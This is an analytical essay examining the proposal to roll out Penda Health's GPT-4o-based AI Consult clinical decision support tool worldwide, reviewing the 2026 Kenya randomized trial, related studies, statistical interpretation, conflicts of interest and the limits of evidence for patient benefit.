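# The case for worldwide rollout of the AI Consult clinical tool after the Kenya trial

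## What AI Consult is and what its researchers propose

AI Consult is a program that reads a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, built the program into its electronic medical record (EMR), the software its clinicians use to write notes, order tests and prescribe. The warnings come from GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) from the US company OpenAI. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write language.

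In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a randomized trial of the tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They found that clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes and treatment plans, but found no significant difference in how their patients fared over the next 14 days. A month later, the US radio network NPR reported that Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial and chief AI officer of the global health nonprofit PATH, was working towards using the tool worldwide.

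### Penda Health and its clinical officers

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers therefore provide much of the primary care. They hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine instead of a medical degree. They diagnose and prescribe independently for patients of every age with every kind of complaint, often with no senior colleague to ask.

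According to a figure cited by Agweyu and colleagues, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs, the World Bank's grouping of all countries below its high-income threshold) occur among people who had already reached the health system. AI Consult adds no clinicians or clinics, so the case for it rests on improving existing visits. The trial did not examine whether the tool lets clinics see more people.

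Penda, a social enterprise founded in 2012, has 16 clinics, mostly in low- and middle-income parts of the city. They are open day and night and have their own laboratories and pharmacies. More than 100 clinical officers handle over 1,000 visits a day. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda as unusually digital for its setting. It has had a cloud-based EMR since 2017, and in 2019 and 2020 it added automatic reminders for some common conditions, based on fixed decision trees. Within a year, by Penda's account, adherence to clinical guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the reminders covered only situations for which someone had written a rule, and clinicians still had trouble with history taking, diagnosis and managing other conditions. An LLM offered a way to cover this much wider range of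 situations.

### One visit, step by step

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* opens with a visit that shows the tool at its best. A four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, and Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought it was a cold.

The current version of AI Consult, version 2, runs without the clinician pressing a button. The EMR starts a check in the background whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves to another part of the screen. The warning in the boy's case concerned his heart rate, so the check must have also used the vital signs in his record.

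The EMR removes names, contact details and national identification numbers, then sends what the clinician has entered so far to GPT-4o over the internet, along with a fixed set of written instructions called a prompt. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarises the relevant Kenyan guidelines, states the task, and gives sample responses for each level of severity. The model's settings keep its answers fairly consistent between runs and limit them to 1,024 tokens. A token is a short word or part of one, and OpenAI charges by the token.

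An answer comes back in under three seconds on average. It consists of a colour, a reason for the colour, and an action for the clinician to consider:

- Green means no concerns and shows as a check mark.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. It shows as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a problem critical to safety. A red alert fills a pop-up window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

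Njeri got a yellow advisory notice to check the boy's heart because it was beating fast. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started him on medication. He may need surgery. Njeri told NPR that the boy would otherwise have just gone home.

The decision was still hers. She could have left the yellow notice unopened, and even after a red alert, a clinician can acknowledge the warning and change nothing. If the clinician changes an entry, AI Consult checks the new version. Patients do not see the screen.

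OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example of the reason and the action in practice. A clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. The reason in the model's answer was that the diagnosis left this anaemia unaddressed, and the recommended action was to look for a cause, such as iron deficiency. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

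Stories like these show how the tool could help someone, but they aren't evidence that it helps patients overall. Another clinician might have listened to the boy's chest without prompting. We also can't tell from the story how many feverish babies had their hearts checked unnecessarily (fever alone speeds up the heart), or how many sick babies went home after a green check mark. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are rarely wrong. To learn whether patients benefit, researchers have to compare many visits with the tool against many without it.

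Much of the work on version 2 went into deciding which problems should get which colour. If a program interrupts too often, clinicians stop reading its warnings, a problem called alert fatigue. Penda wanted missing vital signs to trigger a red alert, since no examination is complete without them. But early versions also raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could not realistically fill, and warned of missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Penda rewrote the prompt to stop this. The first design also had no green check mark, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. All of this tuning took place at Penda with its own staff, and a health system that adopted the tool would have to decide how much of it to redo.

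### Why Penda dropped the button

Version 1, which Penda introduced in February 2024, worked only on request. The clinician clicked a button and chose a prompt for a long consultation, a short summary, a management plan or, from September 2024, a critique of the notes. The answer appeared in a text box. Penda's quality team audited 100 of these cases early on and found no unsafe answers.

Clinicians often did not ask for the tool's advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), which drew on system logs and staff interviews, found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024. That is respectable for new software but still left out about half of all patients. Korom and colleagues put the eventual figure at about 60%, perhaps because use kept rising. The interviews suggested that this was because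 clinicians used the tool in difficult or unclear cases and tended to skip it when a case looked familiar.

Version 1 gave advice only when the clinician pressed a button. This is a serious flaw in a safety net, because a clinician who is confident and wrong has no reason to press it. Njeri thought the boy had a cold, so under version 1 she probably would not have asked for advice or seen a warning about his heart. Obong'o and colleagues cited overconfidence when they advised developers to look for alternatives to tools that wait for a request. Penda had already made this change by the time they published, in version 2, which went live in January 2025.

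Once the checks were automatic, Penda had to decide when to run them. It first tried running them when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda changed the checks to run when the clinician leaves a field.

### Three studies that news reports confuse

Most of the evidence on AI Consult comes from three studies: the trial, the comparison by Korom and colleagues, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reviews version 1. Two of the three share a first author and a year, so plain names help tell them apart.

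| Name | Visits took place | Published | Version | Design | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record review | July to September 2024 | March 2026 | 1 | Physicians judged the records of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button; no comparison group | Agweyu and colleagues, from Kenyan research institutes, PATH and Penda |
| The 2025 error study | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | July 2025 | 2 | Comparison of 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics; physicians looked for errors in a sample of 5,666 | Korom and colleagues, mainly from Penda and OpenAI |
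| The 2026 trial | 22 April to 16 July 2025 | June 2026 | 2 | Randomized trial with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics; researchers followed patients for 14 days | Agweyu and colleagues, from Kenyan research institutes, PATH, Penda and the University of Birmingham |

The order of publication and the version numbering add to the confusion. The oldest version of the tool appears in a paper from 2026. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* described the trial as a test of "the separate AI Consult 2.0 system", as if the error study had examined a different product. Both studies examined version 2 in largely the same clinics, and the trial began four days after the error study ended.

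The two studies measured different things. The error study mainly used process measures, which describe how care was given, such as whether the diagnosis fitted the findings. The main outcome of the 2026 trial was treatment failure, defined as the patient coming back within 14 days with unresolved symptoms, needing an unplanned move to higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Errors in the record can therefore fall while the rate of treatment failure stays the same.

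Robert Korom, Sarah Kiptinness and Najib Adan of Penda co-wrote all three papers, and every visit took place in Penda's clinics, so the papers are not independent assessments of the tool.

### What Mateen and others have proposed

The most direct statement of the proposal is in NPR's article of 23 July 2026, which describes Mateen as "working toward implementing the tool globally" and later as "working toward bringing this tool to healthcare systems around the globe". Both phrases are the reporter's paraphrase. The article gives no timetable, list of countries or conditions that a health system would have to meet first. When quoted directly, Mateen makes a more modest claim, that prompting clinicians with information will have an "important incremental effect".

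It is also unclear what "the tool" would be. Agweyu and colleagues list three separate parts used in the 2026 trial: Penda's customised version of EasyClinic's commercial EMR, including the code that starts the checks; the prompt, which anyone can download; and GPT-4o, to which OpenAI sold access. A health system that wants the whole package for commercial use has to negotiate for it. Alternatively, a health system could write its own prompt and connect a model to its existing EMR. The trial tested the original package, so its results are weaker evidence for a version built from different parts.

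The trial paper does not propose a rollout. Agweyu and colleagues end by calling for larger studies to find out whether modest benefits exist. Mateen signed that conclusion as an author, and working towards wide use does not outright contradict wanting more evidence, but it would be false to say that the paper recommends global use.

On the day the paper came out, the University of Birmingham said in a release titled *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the findings have global relevance, including for high-income health systems. Findings can be relevant everywhere even when they are disappointing. In the same release, Richard Riley, a Birmingham biostatistician and senior author of the paper, said that whether the findings hold in higher-income settings "needs to be evaluated", because the standard of care there is already high. Mateen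 called the results "reassuring but also sobering".

When the trial had only just begun, Mateen said in Global Washington's *AI with Accountability* that he was looking for an answer to the question "Is there a benefit to the patient?" The trial did not show that the tool meets this demanding standard.

The clearest account of what a rollout might involve in practice is an article that doesn't name AI Consult, *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails* (Mateen, 2026). Published ten days before the trial, it argues that African health technology too often succeeds as a pilot and then stalls when someone has to buy it. In the United States, a new service can get a standard billing code, after which any insurer can set a price for it. Most African developers have to negotiate with each purchaser and connect to each facility's records one at a time. Mateen wants PATH to help build the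 missing coding systems, tariffs and procurement routes. PATH has since described, in *From pilots to systems*, two regional centres for Africa and the Asia-Pacific that work alongside Mateen's global team. Its programme also includes trials in Nigeria and Rwanda of LLM tools other than Penda's AI Consult, according to PATH's *Large language models for health equity*.

Penda has gone further than PATH in its own clinics. "We wouldn't want our clinicians practicing without this tool," Korom told iAfrica after the error study. Penda eventually wants to extend such help to community health volunteers and to remote areas with few medical staff, whereas everyone who received the advice in the trial had the training to overrule it. OpenAI intends to pilot a different product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, in other countries, EconoTimes reported. It launched that product in the United States in April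 2026.

### Funding and competing interests

The Gates Foundation paid for the 2026 trial, and PATH, as sponsor, was formally responsible for it. Mateen, who obtained the funding, works for PATH. Korom and Kiptinness hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance while Penda was developing AI Consult. According to Agweyu and colleagues, Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered this help, and neither OpenAI nor the Gates Foundation had any part in the trial's design, analysis or publication. The Gates Foundation also supports NPR's global health reporting, as NPR disclosed in its article.

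OpenAI was much more involved in the 2025 error study. It funded the study, employed seven of the 18 authors, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The raters did not know which visits had involved the tool, which limits how much anyone's hopes could have influenced the scores.

I would not discount the 2026 trial because of these interests. Six Kenyan family physicians from outside the research team judged the main outcome without knowing which group each patient was in, and the researchers published a result that their sponsor and Penda can hardly have wanted. The interests matter more for what happens after the trial, because the people best placed to promote AI Consult also built it, tested it or raised the money for it.

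### The argument for rollout

Nobody has published the argument for worldwide use in full. Pieced together from the papers and public statements, it has five premises:

1. **Care improves.** Clinicians with AI Consult make fewer errors and write better treatment plans.
2. **Clinicians stay in control.** The tool only advises, so a trained person can stop bad advice before it reaches the patient.
3. **The cost is low.** Use of the model came to about four US cents per patient in the 2026 trial.
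4. **The model can be replaced.** AI Consult gives written instructions to a general-purpose model, so Penda or anyone else can substitute a better or cheaper one.
5. **The result carries over to other places.** What worked in Penda's clinics will work in other health systems, at least where clinicians are similarly short of support.

The conclusion is that health systems elsewhere should adopt the tool, and should start before larger trials report.

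The case for rollout depends heavily on the tool's low cost. If a check costs almost nothing, even a very small benefit could justify it, and the lack of a proven effect on patients seems to weaken the case less. That holds only if the harm is smaller than the benefit, so the case also depends on clinicians catching the tool's mistakes. But clinicians who are free to reject bad advice can also ignore good advice, and every useful warning they don't read reduces the benefit.

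When Korom and colleagues say the model can be replaced, they mean that the software will accept another one. A health ministry would want to know whether the new model's advice is as safe as the old one's, and it cannot learn that from the software's design.

Agweyu and colleagues see reasons why the tool might help either more or less elsewhere than at Penda. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which may have left the tool little to improve, so a weaker clinic might gain more. But they warn that results from one private urban network may not hold in rural or public clinics, where staffing and infrastructure differ. In the record review, they add that Penda's clinicians could act on good advice because they had laboratories, supplies and places to refer patients. A correct warning about a baby's heart, for example, is of little use if there is no specialist to refer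 the baby to.

Even if all five premises are true, the question of when to roll out the tool remains open. Once every clinician in a health system has it, there is no group without it for comparison, so the larger study that the trial's researchers call for becomes much harder to run.

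## Whether patients did better in the randomized trial

The 2026 trial did not settle whether AI Consult helps patients. Treatment failure was slightly more common when clinicians had the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than when they did not (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

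### How the trial worked

The researchers randomized clinical officers, even though randomizing patients would have been simpler, because officers can learn from the tool. If the tool had been switched on for a random half of patients, an officer it reminded in the morning to check a feverish child's heart would probably have remembered to do so in the afternoon with the tool off, and both groups of patients would have received much the same care. For the whole trial, 52 officers had AI Consult and 51 used the same EMR without it, and each patient counted in the group of the officer who saw them.

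Randomizing whole clinics would have kept the two kinds of care more separate, but with only 16 clinics, a few unusual ones could have determined the result. Randomizing clinicians has a drawback too. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a different clinician would. The researchers therefore assumed they would need 1.5 times as many patients as a trial that randomized patients individually.

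The clinicians knew which group they were in because only half of them saw warnings. The patients had agreed to take part in a study of an AI tool for clinicians but did not know which group they were in. Research assistants, who also did not know the groups, phoned each patient 3 and 14 days after the visit and kept trying daily if nobody answered.

When a patient reported a problem, two of the six Kenyan family physicians on the panel, each with 10 to 16 years' experience, separately read a summary of the event. The summary left out the clinician's group, and the panel could not see anything AI Consult had written. The two physicians decided whether the event met the criteria for treatment failure and whether it was related to the original complaint. If they disagreed and could not settle it by discussion, a third decided.

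The researchers chose this outcome before seeing the data. A month before the first patient joined, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) stated the aim of having fewer patients return with unresolved problems or need emergency care, and described the same two phone calls.

Treatment failure is a crude measure, though. A patient who comes back with the same cough counts as much as one who dies, and harm that nobody notices within two weeks doesn't count at all. The baby with the heart defect, whom Vyonne Njeri nearly sent home, would have counted as a success in a trial like this one if he had gone home, his fever had passed and nobody had noticed the defect for two weeks. Good advice may also add a "failure" when the tool prompts a clinician to tell a patient to come back if the symptoms persist.

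### From 17,626 patients to 9,347

The largest cut came at the clinic door. The trial left out people who had come for vaccinations, routine antenatal care or other planned visits, and people whom nobody could phone afterwards. It also left out those who needed emergency treatment or referral straight away, who were presumably among the likeliest to do badly. Agweyu and colleagues account for everyone else as follows:

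| Step | Patients removed | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | | 17,626 |
| Not eligible | 6,713 | 10,913 |
| Declined to take part | 322 | 10,591 |
| Saw a clinician who had not joined the trial | 570 | 10,021 |
| Saw clinicians from both groups | 306 | 9,715 |
| No matching record in the EMR | 13 | 9,702 |
| Saw several clinicians from the same group | 254 | 9,448 |
| Withdrew | 11 | 9,437 |
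| Lost to follow-up | 90 | 9,347 |

The researchers call their main analysis "intention-to-treat", which means that everyone stays in the group to which they were randomly assigned, regardless of what happens later. Dropping people after assignment can bias the comparison. According to the paper's methods section, patients whose care crossed between the groups stayed in the analysis. But the flow diagram shows that the analysis excluded the 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups, as well as the 254 who saw several clinicians from one group. The term is accurate for the clinicians, since all 103 stayed in their assigned groups, but it overstates how fully the analysis、included patient visits.

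These exclusions probably did not change the result, but they could have. A patient may see a second clinician because a shift ends or because the patient has come back for a review, and in the second case the exclusion may depend on how the patient is doing. The 254 exclusions were split almost evenly, with 130 in the tool group and 124 in the other, which is reassuring. The 306 can't be split this way because those patients belonged to both groups.

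The researchers also lost track of about twice as many patients in the tool group as in the other group, 61 against 29. Even if one in ten of them had a treatment failure, that would add about six failures to the tool group and three to the other.

Researchers often add a "per-protocol" analysis, which drops visits that broke the trial's rules, to see whether the result holds up. Here it gave the same adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, but this adds little confirmation because the analysis differed from the main one by only 33 control visits and one treatment failure. Those visits were probably among the 45 in which an EMR settings error had turned on AI Consult for control clinicians.

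### How more failures became a lower odds ratio

The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. The odds of treatment failure were 102 to 4,591 with the tool and 94 to 4,560 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08, so the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which means the odds were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment.

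An adjustment can reverse a result in this way when the two groups come from different places. The groups in this trial matched well on age, sex and diagnosis but badly on clinic. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and under 9% of those in the control group. Pipeline supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the control group. Kawangware had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the control group. The researchers describe randomizing clinicians in small blocks but don't describe doing so separately within each clinic, which would have prevented much of this imbalance.

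Suppose that patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure than patients at Pipeline, regardless of who treated them. The patient numbers below come from the trial, but the failure figures are invented for illustration.

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 44 of 1,088 (4.0%) | 20 of 401 (5.0%) |
| Pipeline | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 12 of 585 (2.1%) |
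| Both together | 45 of 1,178 (3.8%) | 32 of 986 (3.2%) |

In this example the tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where a larger share of patients do badly. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model reduces the problem by giving each clinic its own underlying failure rate.

The model also allows for differences between clinicians. In the raw totals, an officer who saw 300 patients counts ten times as much as one who saw 30. The model reduces that difference in weight, so a single busy officer with an unlucky run of patients can't dominate the result. This could also have helped reverse the estimate. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how many failures each clinic had in each group, so outsiders cannot yet tell what contributed most to the reversal. The researchers have promised to release anonymized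 data by the end of June 2027, which will let anyone check.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the raw one mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. But a result whose direction depends on the statistical model is weaker evidence than one that also appears in the raw counts. Adjusting further for factors such as the patient's age and diagnosis and the clinician's experience moved the odds ratio to 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.03), which is slightly more favourable to the tool but still not statistically significant.

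Two public accounts of the trial seem to contradict each other. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and added that it was not statistically significant. In the raw counts, the tool group had eight more treatment failures than the group without the tool. The University of Birmingham gave the raw rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, but left out the adjusted estimate, so its readers could conclude that the tool did slightly worse. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete, because readers need both figures and the reason they differ.

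### What the result rules out

The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08. Loosely, this means the data fit reasonably well with effects ranging from a 45% cut in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% rise. The p-value was 0.13, so if the tool had no effect, about 13 in 100 such trials would still produce a difference at least this large. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5 in 100. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), statistical significance does not establish that a difference is real or large, and a confidence interval is often more informative because it gives both the possible size of an effect and the uncertainty around it.

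Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer treatment failures for every 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. If the central estimate is right, the tool would prevent about five treatment failures a day among Penda's patients.

The figure of 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients looks optimistic. About 20 in 1,000 patients had a treatment failure without the tool, so 13 fewer would be a reduction of almost two thirds. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, which comes from a different statistical model, extends only to a 45% reduction, or about 9 fewer. The raw counts, without any adjustment, give a range from about 4 fewer to 7 more, and that range would be wider still after allowing for patients who share a clinician.

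These results do not show that the tool has no effect. To show that, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, perhaps 2 failures per 1,000 either way, and then run a trial big enough for the whole range to fall within those limits. The range in this trial is much too wide. Agweyu and colleagues write in their summary that the tool "did not reduce short-term treatment failure", which is a stronger claim than their data support. In their discussion, they write more carefully that a large benefit is unlikely but that they cannot exclude a small one.

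The trial is evidence against a dramatic benefit. A fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1% would be an odds ratio of about 0.5, just outside the confidence interval. If the adjustment is sound, the trial also makes a large rise in treatment failures unlikely. Advocates of rollout can fairly say that the best estimate favours the tool, but not that the trial showed patients doing better.

### Individual clinics and kinds of patient

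A tool can work well on average but badly in some clinics. Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured AI Consult. This is weaker evidence than 16 separate results would be, because all the estimates come from one model that pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, most strongly where the clinic has little data. Kawangware had 24 control patients. At a failure rate of about 2%, the expected number of treatment failures among them is about 0.5, so the clinic's estimate must come largely from the other clinics' data.

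In the same model, the estimated effect varied little between clinics, with a typical clinic's odds ratio within about 25% of the average. But the data are also compatible with a typical clinic's odds ratio differing from the average by almost a factor of two. The trial therefore gives only weak support to the idea that the tool works equally well everywhere, even within Penda.

The researchers also compared adults with children, weekdays with weekends, days with nights, and patients who had one of the conditions that the trial followed closely with patients who did not. They found no sign that the tool worked better for any of these patients, but they had little chance of detecting a difference. Only 356 patients came at night and 561 at weekends. At the trial's overall rate, that would mean seven or eight treatment failures at night and about 12 at weekends, split between the trial's two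 arms.

### Hospitalizations and deaths

There were 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths during the trial, and independent reviewers concluded that the tool had caused none of them. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the tool group (0.3%) and 17 in the control group (0.4%) were hospitalized or died.

By coincidence the adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94. The tool could have prevented most serious events or nearly doubled them, and the trial had too few of them (31) to tell which. Agweyu and colleagues say in their abstract that the tool "was safe", but their discussion is a better guide. There they caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. The reviewers' judgement that no death was due to the tool helps, but reviewers can more easily spot bad advice than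 a problem that a clinician missed because a green check mark was reassuring.

### How large a trial would have to be

Researchers choose the size of a trial by deciding how big an effect they want to be able to detect. Here they aimed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, with an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the tool really did that. For a simple comparison of two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

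n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 patients per group, or 4,600 in all. Multiplying by 1.5 because patients share clinicians, and allowing for a 10% loss to follow-up, brings the total to about 7,700. The researchers set a higher target of 9,000 and exceeded it.

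The difference between the two percentages is squared at the bottom of the formula, so the numbers climb steeply as the effect shrinks. These are the results for smaller effects under the same assumptions:

| Fall in treatment failure | Fewer failures per 1,000 patients | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 10 | about 7,700 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 5 | about 36,000 |
| 2% to 1.8% | 2 | about 244,000 |

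The middle row matches the effect that the trial estimated, 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Even if AI Consult does have that effect, a trial of this size had about a two in three chance of producing no statistically significant result.

Agweyu and colleagues attribute the trial's limited precision partly to a lower rate of treatment failure than they had anticipated. This is puzzling, because their calculation assumed a rate of 2% without the tool and the trial found 2.0%. Their other reason, that they had planned for a larger effect than they observed, is much more convincing. Halving treatment failure was a lot to expect from software that only gives advice, in clinics where the rate was already only 2%.

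Enrolling more patients would not be enough, because each additional patient of the same clinician adds less new information and mostly shows more about that clinician. On the trial's planning assumptions, 103 clinicians would be too few to reliably detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, however many patients they saw. A larger trial of the same design would need more clinicians, but Penda has only a little over 100 clinical officers. The trial would have to include other providers or have the same clinicians work with the tool in some periods and without it in others, which brings back the problem that they may remember what they learned from the tool.

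### Where 100,000 and 139,000 come from

The paper mentions a figure of more than 100,000 patients, and Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000.

After the first meeting of the trial's safety monitoring board, PATH hired two independent academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to estimate how large the trial would have to be to make a reduction in serious adverse events a second main outcome. According to Agweyu and colleagues, Das and Watson's simulations showed that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. That number concerns hospitalization and death, not treatment failure. The paper dates the communication of these results to 25 July 2025, nine days after enrolment had ended. The researchers and the other parties involved decided not to extend the trial, citing logistics and resources.

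The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. At that pace, extending the trial to 139,000 patients would have taken over three years, and GPT-4o would have been badly out of date by then.

NPR's article links Mateen's figure of 139,000 to treatment failures, which he called "just too rare in primary care", but does not explain the calculation. Two readings are plausible under the formula above. The figure may be the exact version of the paper's "more than 100,000", since about 135,000 patients would be enough to detect a 30% fall in hospitalizations and deaths from the control group's rate. It would also be about right for detecting a 13% fall in treatment failure, from 2% to a little over 1.7%. It can't be the number needed to confirm the 23% reduction that NPR reported in the same passage, because roughly 40,000 patients would be enough for that, provided the trial had enough clinicians.

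If any informative trial needed 139,000 patients, a health ministry might reasonably decide on rollout without waiting for one. A trial about a third of that size is still a big undertaking, but clinics in many countries see that many patients within weeks.

### Why a real benefit could have gone unseen

The researchers give several reasons, besides the trial's size, why it might not have shown a benefit even if the tool helps patients. They can test some of these reasons better than others with their data.

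Alastair Denniston, a co-author, said in the University of Birmingham's release that much of primary care deals with common illnesses, many of which clear up by themselves. Better advice cannot improve the outcome of a cold that would clear up anyway. The low rate of treatment failure fits this explanation. A proper test would involve patients whose illnesses do not go away untreated, and the trial had few of them. At the overall rate, the 1,098 patients with closely followed conditions, such as high blood pressure, diabetes and malnutrition, would have had only about 23 treatment failures.

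The trial's figures count against the suggestion by Agweyu and colleagues that Penda's audits had left the tool little to improve. Notes and plans were better in the tool group, so there was room for improvement. Penda may well be better than most clinics in Kenya, but in the control group only 79 of 170 patients with a high fever got the right decision about antibiotics, including the decision to give none, and only 92 of 1,578 patients classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes were tested.

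Control clinicians may also have picked up good habits from colleagues who had the tool. The two groups saw patients in separate rooms, and control clinicians could not open AI Consult with their own logins, but they shared clinics and presumably talked. This would shrink the difference between the groups, but it cannot have erased it, because their notes still differed. The researchers could investigate further by checking whether control clinicians did better in clinics where more of their colleagues had the tool.

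Control clinicians could also have learned from AI Consult, which the paper does not list among its limitations. Because version 1 and the 2025 error study came before the trial, some of these clinicians had probably used the tool before they lost access for the trial. If they remembered its advice, the trial measured the benefit of keeping AI Consult switched on, which may be smaller than the benefit of introducing it to clinicians who have never used it. Comparing control clinicians with and without earlier access would help test this.

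The 14-day follow-up is the hardest limitation to overcome. Untreated high blood pressure or diabetes does most of its damage over years, so a patient who starts treatment because of a warning will rarely look different two weeks later. Reanalyzing the phone calls can't reveal a benefit that takes years to appear. Penda could search its records for later visits by the same patients, but it would miss those who went elsewhere or died at home.

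## Whether better notes and treatment plans justify deployment

Since the 2026 trial left open whether patients benefit, the case for rollout depends on inferring that their health will improve because clinicians with AI Consult write better notes and treatment plans, and better care leads to better health. On this reasoning, health systems should adopt the tool without waiting for proof in patients. Agweyu and colleagues support part of this reasoning but do not go on to recommend deployment. They cite a 1966 essay by Avedis Donabedian, a founder of research on the quality of medical care, and write that small improvements in process "may ultimately translate into meaningful gains for patient outcomes" if theories like his hold.

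The inference fails if the improvement is mostly in the writing, or if the care that improves has little bearing on how patients fare.

### What the graders found in 2,000 records

The six Kenyan family physicians who judged treatment failure also graded the records of 2,000 visits. The tool group scored higher on all the scales. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.68 for a comprehensive note (1.24 to 2.27) and 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). Chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

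An odds ratio of 1.7 means an increase of less than 70% in the number of good plans, and the increase is smaller when more plans are already good without the tool. If half of the plans written without the tool earned a good grade, about 63% of those written with it would. If 90% did, about 94% would with the tool.

The paper describes removing the clinician's group from the summaries that the panel used to judge treatment failure, but does not describe doing the same for these records. Even if the group was hidden, the panel might have guessed it, because the EMR lets clinicians copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record and a physician who reads hundreds of notes may come to recognise the model's phrasing. When clinicians copied suggestions, the panel was partly grading GPT-4o's writing.

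### Decisions that did not improve

The researchers also looked at specific decisions, where style matters less. They found no significant difference in any of these:

| Decision | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | Favours the tool if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) | above 1 |
| Incorrect prescription of malaria drugs | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) | below 1 |
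| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) | above 1 |
| Starting treatment for high blood pressure | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) | above 1 |
| Diagnosis of acute malnutrition in children | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) | above 1 |
| Referral of malnourished children to a nutritionist | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) | above 1 |

Most of these intervals are too wide to tell us much. The one for malaria drugs would fit a large fall in wrong prescriptions or a tripling of them. On antibiotics, Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of prescribing them for fever is deeply ingrained, or that the trial had too few feverish patients to show a change. (Spending on antibiotics did fall slightly across all patients.)

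The result for new diagnoses of high blood pressure is more informative, because its upper limit of 1.08 leaves little room for improvement. This is disappointing, since a background check ought to catch cases that clinicians miss. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, but a program can spot it from readings already in the record.

Clinicians with AI Consult classed significantly fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (odds ratio 0.88, 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this apparent shortcoming arose because the tool had identified some patients as already having diabetes, which moved them out of the "at risk" category and could spare them unnecessary screening.

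This is possible, and counting the patients with known diabetes in each group would help test it. Chance could also be the explanation, since the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

The overall grades rose even though these decisions stayed much the same. The explanation most favourable to AI Consult is that it helps with the many less common problems that nobody had written a rule for, such as an overlooked anaemia, which is what Penda built it to do. The graders may also have been rewarding fuller notes.

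### What the 2025 error study adds

Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have AI Consult. Some left before the study began, and the final groups were 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. February was an induction month, and the main results come from 1 March to 18 April 2025.

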